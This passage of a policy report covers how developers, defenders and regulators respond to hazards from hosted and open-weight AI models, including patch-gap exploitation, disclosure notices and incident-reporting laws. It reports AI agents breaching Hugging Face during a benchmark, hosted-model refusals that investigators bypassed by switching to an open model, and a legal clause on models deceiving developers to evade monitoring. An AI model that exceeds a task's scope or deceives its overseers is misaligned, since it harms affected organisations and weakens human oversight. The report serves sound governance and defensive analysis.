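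Suppose criminals use a downloaded model to imitate people's voices and ask their relatives for money. A paper by Bernardi and colleagues divides the possible responses into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance discourages the dangerous use, for instance through criminal penalties. Defence blocks or limits the first harm after someone has misused the model, as when a bank delays an unusual transfer and phones the customer. Remedy reduces the damage that follows, for instance by refunding the victim quickly. The paper applies these categories to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control over AI.

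Many of these measures work only if somebody notices the attack, so the table lists detection separately. The examples are illustrative.

| Hazard | Steps that make the attack harder | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Repair software, strengthen logins, separate critical systems from the internet | Watch networks for unusual activity | Cancel stolen passwords, restore data from backups |
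| Biological attack | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, check who is buying | Test patients and waste water for unusual pathogens | Treat and isolate patients, develop vaccines |
| Fraud | Delay unusual payments, confirm requests by a second route | Look for the same pattern across many accounts | Freeze the money, refund victims |

Bernardi and colleagues expect some of this to happen by itself, but think adequate protection will take foresight and considerable investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which proposes a way to measure resilience, describes a tension between preserving an existing system and changing it. For example, a hospital that restores the same outdated computers after an attack may recover quickly, but it remains just as vulnerable to the next attack.

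### How much warning hosted models give

The most capable models are usually hosted, so a hazard that first appears in a hosted model is a warning of what people will soon be able to download. In October, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber tests was GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

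The gap in general ability is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed models and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The cyber estimates are a better guide for network defenders, but they are averages over many tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards may have lowered the hosted models' scores, but defenders should not assume they have six months for every kind of attack.

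The length of the gap affects how long customers have to install patches. Suppose a developer takes 30 days to confirm a hazard and warn software vendors. The vendors write patches in 45 days, CERT/CC's usual period, and customers take another 90 days to install them. The total is 165 days, which just fits into six months. If the gap were only 93 days, the patches would be ready after 75 days and customers would have 18 days to install them.

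These estimates compare open models with closed models that are already in use. If someone discovers a hazard four months after a hosted model's release, only two or three months may remain before open models catch up. A new elicitation method that works on existing open-weight models gives no advance warning.

Amateurs may get the ability later than well-funded groups, because the largest open-weight models need expensive machines. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

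### Early access for defenders through Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, which used Mythos Preview to scan their own code for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join if they met the project's entry requirements. Anthropic chooses the members, so a small company whose software runs in many hospitals may have to depend on someone else to scan its code.

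Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides the clearest evidence that early access can help. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April after gaining access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's own account, attributes the change partly to better models and partly to Mozilla's improved methods for steering them and filtering out false leads.

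Few software projects have a staff as large as Mozilla's. In late May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws the partners had found. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that open-source maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 of the flaws, about 6%.

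In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that so few flaws had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic withheld details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The project was only two months old, so the low number of fixes is less surprising. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is normal in coordinated disclosure, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how serious the flaws are.

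Anthropic has since published a ledger of findings and claimed that 421 had been fixed. The security company VulnCheck examined the ledger about five months into the project and could not reproduce that total. The main list contained 82 flaws with CVE numbers and 77 advisories from the code-sharing site GitHub, which add up to only 159 even if none overlap. Some fixes never receive a public identifier, so the claim may still be true, but the ledger does not prove it. VulnCheck still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

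### What defenders can finish before open models catch up

A patch protects nobody until users install it, and attackers can use a model to work out what it repairs. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can see a repair before Mozilla sends it to users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that exploiting this delay is now cheap. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks would have needed only one click from a victim.

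An AI model can use a patch to build an attack even when the software's source code is secret. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built complete attacks from 8 of them. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users update slowly, but an attacker who can work from the patch does not need the report.

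The number of security patches is also growing. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). A company that tests every update for weeks before installing it will fall behind. For ordinary office computers, automatic installation is now probably safer, even though a faulty update will occasionally break something.

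In six months, most organisations can install available updates, require a second proof of identity at login, and practise restoring their data. They can rarely replace equipment such as hospital scanners or factory control systems in that time, and it may run software that nobody updates any more. Owners can disconnect these machines from the internet or restrict which computers can reach them, and should start with the ones whose failure could injure people.

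### When safeguards block the defenders

Hugging Face needed AI to investigate an attack in July 2026, but the safeguards on hosted models hindered the investigation. AI agents had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, the agents stole credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intrusion.

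Staff then wanted to use a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs contained real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

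The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models. According to Willison, OpenAI disclosed five days later that it had been testing an unreleased model on a hacking benchmark.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it before an emergency. The company benefits commercially from open models, but the advice is sound for any organisation with suitable hardware. Smaller organisations could instead ask the developer of a hosted model for verified access in advance, though they would then have to send the developer their logs. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

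The lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2 useful here also makes it dangerous. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

### How far good security practice helps

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), criminals combined programs originally built to test network defences, most prominently Artex, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The programs search exhaustively, work faster than people and cost little to run.

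The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were easy to detect because they generated so much activity, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. These findings cover only the attacks the NCSC knows about, so they probably leave out some of the best-hidden ones. They are still good evidence that basic measures work against the kind of attack most organisations now face.

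But good practice is hard to follow everywhere, and the people who repair systems have limited time. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the risks after many critical flaws were disclosed in October, and cited reports that emergency responders were strained. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing flaws. But strained responders have little capacity to handle more attacks.

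Stronger models may also defeat networks that follow good practice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

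AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network lacked recent updates and had no staff to respond to alarms. A configuration error also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Good practice includes installing updates and responding to alarms, so the test does not contradict the NCSC's finding. But it suggests that organisations will have to rely more on detecting intruders and recovering from attacks. If open models remain six to seven months behind, people could download an open model with similar skills by about the middle of 2027.

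### Why biological hazards are harder to prepare for

The NCSC's reassuring finding does not apply to biology. Good practice stops most cyberattacks because the repairs already exist, and a company that installs them protects itself even if its neighbours do nothing. Nobody can update the human body this way. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Western regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until December. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than the six or seven months that defenders may have in cybersecurity. Researchers also need to know which pathogen they are facing, but tests of a model may show only that it helps with a broad class of pathogens.

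Defenders may get no more warning in biology than in cybersecurity. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks. The model also refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and refuse or investigate a match. This screening is the closest equivalent to a software update, because companies can quickly add a newly recognised danger to their lists. But one supplier that does not screen can fill an order that all the others refuse, and screening cannot stop someone who already has the pathogen.

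A biological attacker faces delays that a hacker does not, because buying materials and working in a laboratory take time. Purchases leave records, which gives the police and suppliers a chance to notice. Governments can also prepare without knowing which pathogen an attacker will use, for instance by stockpiling protective masks, improving ventilation in public buildings and testing wastewater. Rebuilding ventilation takes years, so governments would be too late if they waited to start until a hosted model showed a dangerous ability.

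A single failure could also do more harm with a pathogen than with a cyberattack. Suppose good practice stops 99 of every 100 cyberattacks. The remaining one might close a company for weeks, but backups could restore most of its data. A single release of a contagious pathogen could kill people who had taken every precaution. Preparation can reduce that harm, but it is a poor substitute for keeping the dangerous ability out of published weights.

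## Warning downstream developers, users and authorities

Hospitals and companies can prepare for an attack only if someone warns them. Businesses that have built products on the hazardous model also need a warning, since customers may stay at risk until those businesses change their products. Several laws now require developers to inform the authorities, but mostly after someone has been harmed.

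### Who needs a warning

Suppose a fictional company, Northlake, publishes an open-weight model called Aster 2. A cloud company offers the model as a service. A small firm fine-tunes the weights on medical text and publishes the result as Aster-Med. A software company uses Aster-Med in a program that summarises patients' records. A clinic buys the program, and the doctors who use it may never have heard of Aster 2.

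When a researcher reports a hazard in Aster 2, each downstream organization needs different information. The cloud company needs to know which versions to replace. The maker of Aster-Med has to find out whether its fine-tuning removed the hazard or made it worse. The software company needs to know which features to switch off until it has a fix, and the clinic needs to know whether it can safely keep using the program.

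Most organisations in the supply chain know only their own suppliers and customers. Northlake has a contract with the cloud company but no dealings with the clinic, so somebody has to pass the warning on at every step. If each of the four steps from Northlake to the doctors had an 80% chance of working, the warning would have only about a 41% chance of reaching the doctors. If each step also took a week, the warning would take four weeks to arrive.

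A public notice is faster because everyone can read it at once. But it helps the clinic only if the clinic knows that its program contains a version of Aster 2. Companies that sell AI products should therefore tell customers which model and version they use, and update them when either changes.

### Why a fix may not reach every user

Northlake can repair its hosted service for all its customers at once, but they still need a notice, and Northlake has their contact details. A new classifier may block some of their legitimate requests, and a customer that has pinned an old version may have to change its settings. Customers can also search their own records for misuse, and they often know who the end users are when Northlake does not.

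Publishing a fix for downloaded weights is only the first step. The maker of Aster-Med has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected version, and the software company then has to check that the program's summaries are still accurate before the clinic can install an update. If the maker of Aster-Med has gone out of business, the software company has to do the fine-tuning too or choose another model.

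A hazard can also start in the middle of the supply chain. Casper and colleagues point out that a long chain lets more people introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to tell who is accountable. If the fine-tuning of Aster-Med caused the problem, its maker has to warn the software company, and should also tell Northlake in case other modified versions have the same fault.

Northlake does not know who has its weights, because download counts don't identify anyone. It can find some modified versions through the original model's page on Hugging Face, which lists public versions whose uploaders named that model as their starting point. The list omits private copies and versions whose uploaders did not name the original. Northlake could have required contact details before download, but this would have put off some legitimate users and would not have identified anyone who got the files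 from someone else.

Warning users is easier when it doesn't require identifying them. Programs that run open-weight models could check a public list of hazardous versions when they start, and display a warning if they find a match. Attackers would ignore the warning, but a small company that installed a model a year ago and forgot about it might respond.

### What a useful notice contains

The table shows a notice Northlake might publish about a jailbreak of Aster 2. All the details are invented.

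| Part | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Status | First version, 1 March. Northlake and one outside tester have confirmed the flaw. |
| Affected versions | Aster 2.0 in all sizes, whether downloaded or used through Northlake or a cloud company. Aster-Med 1 and 14 other known modified versions, listed on the download page. Assume that any other model built on Aster 2.0 is affected. Aster 1 resisted the attack in our tests. |
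| What the flaw allows | Users can get past the model's refusals and obtain help with writing malicious software. If the model can run code, it can also test and correct that software. The flaw does not expose other users' data. |
| Severity | High, as of 1 March. Weaker public models gave much less help with the same tasks. We have found no misuse on our own service, but we cannot see how people use downloaded copies. |
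| What to do now | Switch off code execution for users whose identity you have not checked. Install our free safety classifier, version 3. Keep your request records for 30 days if your contracts and the law allow it. |
| Fix | Our own service: fixed on 27 February, no action needed. Cloud services: due by 5 March. Downloads: install Aster 2.1. Modified models: repeat your fine-tuning on Aster 2.1, then test the result. The model still has the underlying ability, so keep the classifier running. |
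| How to check the fix | Compare the fingerprint of your file with the one on our download page. Makers of modified models can apply for a private test, in which a repaired model should resist at least 198 of 200 attempts. |
| Next update | 8 March, even if nothing has changed. |

A model's name alone is not enough to identify which system has a flaw. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, the API or other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the version, how the person reporting it accessed the model, and where that person was, since local laws differ. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Notices also need enough detail for readers to tell whether their own copy is affected.

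Stating what the flaw does not do is also useful. A clinic that reads about a "high severity" flaw may fear for its patients' data and shut the program down, when in this case it could wait for the update. Readers can use the promised date of the next update to judge how long to rely on the current advice.

The notice must leave out the prompts, any harmful output and the steps of the technique. The interim advice can also reveal the attack. If Northlake told customers to block requests written in one unusual format, attackers would know what to try. Advice to switch off code execution would reveal much less. If only a specific filter works, Northlake should send it privately to companies whose identity it has checked, although this leaves out small businesses it has never heard of.

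Testing a fix poses a similar problem, since anyone who runs the attack on their own machine can read the prompts. The public check in the notice therefore only confirms that the user has the right file. It does not work for modified models, which have different fingerprints, so their makers need the private test. An outside testing organisation could run that test for makers Northlake cannot vet.

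### Where CVE numbers help and where they do not

Software vendors warn users about flaws through security advisories. Most advisories carry a CVE number, which identifies a single publicly known flaw. Log4Shell, for instance, is CVE-2021-44228. Vendors, researchers and scanning programs use the same number, so a company that receives advisories from 20 suppliers can tell when they concern the same flaw. It can then search for the flawed component in its software bill of materials, a list of the parts in each program it uses.

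Carnegie Mellon University reports that CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers and public notes about AI flaws to alert tool vendors, integrators and users. This works well for flaws in the software around a model. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw that could let an attacker steal a company's data by sending an email to a user of its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they could still use the number to look up the flaw and ask whether it had affected them.

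Jailbreaks fit the CVE system less well. Products normally share a CVE number if they contain the same flawed code, and get separate numbers otherwise. The jailbreaks that CERT/CC publicised in 2025 affected services with no known code in common. Giving each service its own number would hide that one technique affected them all, while a single number would make it hard to record which companies had fixed the problem.

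A CVE record also lists affected and fixed versions, but the developer of a hosted model can change its behaviour without changing its version number. Even when the version is clear, "fixed" may mean only that the attack now works in 1 of 100 attempts instead of 60. A dangerous ability is even harder to record, because a model that is good at finding security flaws may be working as its developer intended.

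A reference number would be more useful for AI if it identified the hazard and linked to a list of models, each with the date of its last test and the success rate. A modified model that nobody had tested would be listed as "presumed affected". Somebody would have to maintain the list, which could run to thousands of entries for a popular open-weight model, so it would make sense to start with the most downloaded versions.

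### Duties to inform under European law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for informing businesses and reporting to authorities. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare and update documentation for companies that intend to build on it. The documentation has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations, so a developer that learns of a serious hazard probably has to revise it. But the developer only has to make the documentation available, so a company that has already read it may not notice the change.

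The duty also does not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Northlake might therefore not have to give the maker of Aster-Med any documentation. Where the duty does apply, a downstream company can file a complaint under Article 89 if it thinks the developer has broken the rules.

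Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain outcomes, as quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on a related duty. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists these outcomes as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

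The European Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report may leave gaps as long as the developer records what it does not yet know. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain which inputs and outputs led to the harm and how any safeguards failed.

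Developers who sign the Code also promise to tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents to the developer. These reports are valuable to developers of open-weight models, who have no logs to search. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the Commission has published a reporting template and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

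These rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, so the rules may not yet protect people who build on those models.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in hiring and medicine, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. The European Commission had expected this to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus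 did not postpone Article 73 itself, but the article will probably have little effect until those rules apply. If the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report will usually go to the AI Office.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how users can protect themselves. The Act applies to a coding tool that customers install, for example, but probably not to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

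### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains. It requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
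- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An incident report can be brief, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also submit reports. According to the State of California, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on these incidents by 1 January 2027.

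New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's law. But New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting.

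According to a memorandum by New York's governor, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), if an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the original developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This is sensible, since Northlake could not explain exactly how someone else's version of Aster 2 had caused an accident. It also means the authorities may have to find the maker of the modified version themselves.

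The incident-reporting rules in both states require reports to authorities, but not to the businesses that build on a model. The table compares these rules with the European duties.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | A company intends to build on a general-purpose model | None fixed; the developer keeps the documentation up to date | Downstream companies |
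| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Code of Practice, update of the risk report | Good reason to think that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | A reasonable time for the update, then 5 business days to share it | AI Office |
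| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | At most 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited flaw or severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, final report later | National cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA; affected users |
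| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services, or an authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |

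### Hazards that trigger no report

Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to one. An incident triggers most of the duties in the table. If a researcher discovers the jailbreak of Aster 2 before anyone has misused it, Northlake has no serious incident to report in Europe and no critical safety incident to report in California or New York.

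The Cyber Resilience Act would not help either, because nobody has exploited the flaw. The Act might not apply even after criminals began using the jailbreak, because it counts a flaw as actively exploited when a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A criminal who jailbreaks a downloaded copy of Aster 2 on their own laptop is the system's owner.

The jailbreak Amazon found for Fable 5 in June 2026 would probably not have counted as an incident under any of these laws, since nobody had used it to cause harm. The US government heard about it only because Amazon's chief executive happened to mention it.

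The Code of Practice comes closest to covering hazards. It requires developers to update a model's risk report, called a Model Report, when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Examples of what could undermine it include near misses, a change in how much computing power the model uses, and better evaluation methods. A new elicitation method that made an old model much more capable could therefore require an update even if no harm had occurred.

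The developer also has to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. If it lists a universal jailbreak, discovering one clearly calls for an update. But a developer that describes its conditions vaguely can more easily argue that nothing important has changed. The Code covers only models with systemic risk, and the update goes to the AI Office. The developer may have to publish a summary, but it does not have to send a warning to the companies that use the model.

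The American laws make one narrow exception, under which a model's deception of its developer can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is hurt. The Code calls for developers to report a serious breach, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, within five days. In California, that break-in would apparently qualify as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes or the harm had been catastrophic.

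New York originally took a broader approach. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered critical failures of a model's technical controls, if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. A serious jailbreak could have qualified. The amendment published by the New York State Senate replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law.

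Waiting for harm before requiring a report has some advantages. A death is usually easier to establish than the danger of a jailbreak, which people can dispute for weeks. Some leading models have so many universal jailbreaks that an office receiving a report on each would struggle to pick out the important ones. A developer might also look less hard for flaws if every discovery created legal work, and a government archive of unfixed jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves.

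A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It could require a developer to notify the authorities within 72 hours of confirming a hazard that it grades as high or critical on a published scale, and to leave the working prompts out of the first report. For open-weight models, the same deadline could apply to a public notice like Northlake's, unless the authorities agreed to a delay so that likely targets could prepare. The developer would still assign the grade, so an outside tester would need the right to challenge it.

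California may move in this direction. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), its governor ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend, by 16 November, ways to expand incident reporting. Moses notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. Until the law changes, a company that builds on someone else's model can ask for a contract clause requiring prompt notice of serious hazards. The maker of Aster-Med has no such contract to negotiate because it only downloaded the weights.

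## What governments can order and who is liable

If a developer does nothing after a warning, a government can try to order it to act, and people who are harmed can sue. Legislators wrote most of the relevant American law for other products. The United States used export controls to force Fable 5 offline in June 2026, and its courts will probably judge developers that are slow to act by rules developed for cars and machinery. The European Union has newer laws on both government orders and liability but little experience using them.

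### The legal basis of the June 2026 directive

The directive to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, sends these letters privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

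Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

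Commerce had never used these powers so broadly. According to Mayer Brown, it was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. BIS had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter required a licence for foreign persons of every nationality.

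The hardest legal question is whether a person who uses a hosted model receives an export. The law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users see the answers to their prompts but not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can use the answers to train a copy of the model. The essay counters that the rule excludes the compiled version of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

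Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but distinguished three things it might be trying to control. The weights are the clearest of the three, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users. Particular answers, such as code for a cyberattack, are another. They might count as technology if someone needs them to develop or use a controlled item. This theory would have suited the hazard best, but the letter named two whole models and did not specify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

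On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology, and what would persuade it to lift the controls (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

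A court might have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next developer will not know whether it has to comply. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Anthropic has also called for legal rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

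### What the executive order of 2 June does and does not authorise

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

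All of this happens before a model's general release. The order has no procedure for hazards discovered afterwards and gives no one the power to withdraw a model. It did create a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, which could help likely targets if a model proved unexpectedly good at hacking.

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite the framework as a legal basis for licensing, but the clause does not forbid licensing under other laws. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, so the directive to Anthropic did not conflict with the order, although it went against the order's stated preference for voluntary cooperation.

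The directive probably also made the framework less voluntary, because a company is more likely to submit its next model for testing if it has seen the government shut down a competitor's in an afternoon. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers models already in use.

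A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would provide clearer authority. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Like most reporting laws, it would apply only after harm had occurred.

### The European power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

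The current text of the EU AI Act's *Article 93* (European Commission) explicitly allows the Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively orders, because the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

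The Act lets the AI Office take smaller steps before making such a request. It can demand documents under Article 91, then evaluate the model under Article 92 through an API or even the source code. It can also open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. No comparable procedure backed Anthropic's promises to the US government in June.

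Read literally, Article 93 could make it easier for the Commission to demand a withdrawal than a patch. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would probably want an evaluation before taking such a drastic step, because the developer could challenge the demand in court.

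So far, the Commission has moved slowly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

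This pace partly reflects a deliberate choice. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the first choice, with formal powers available if those discussions fail. The office is also short of people. Christoph cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Article 93 seems most useful against a developer that refuses for several weeks to fix a known problem. In a fast-moving emergency, the Commission would depend on the developer to act voluntarily.

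### Orders against downloaded weights and foreign developers

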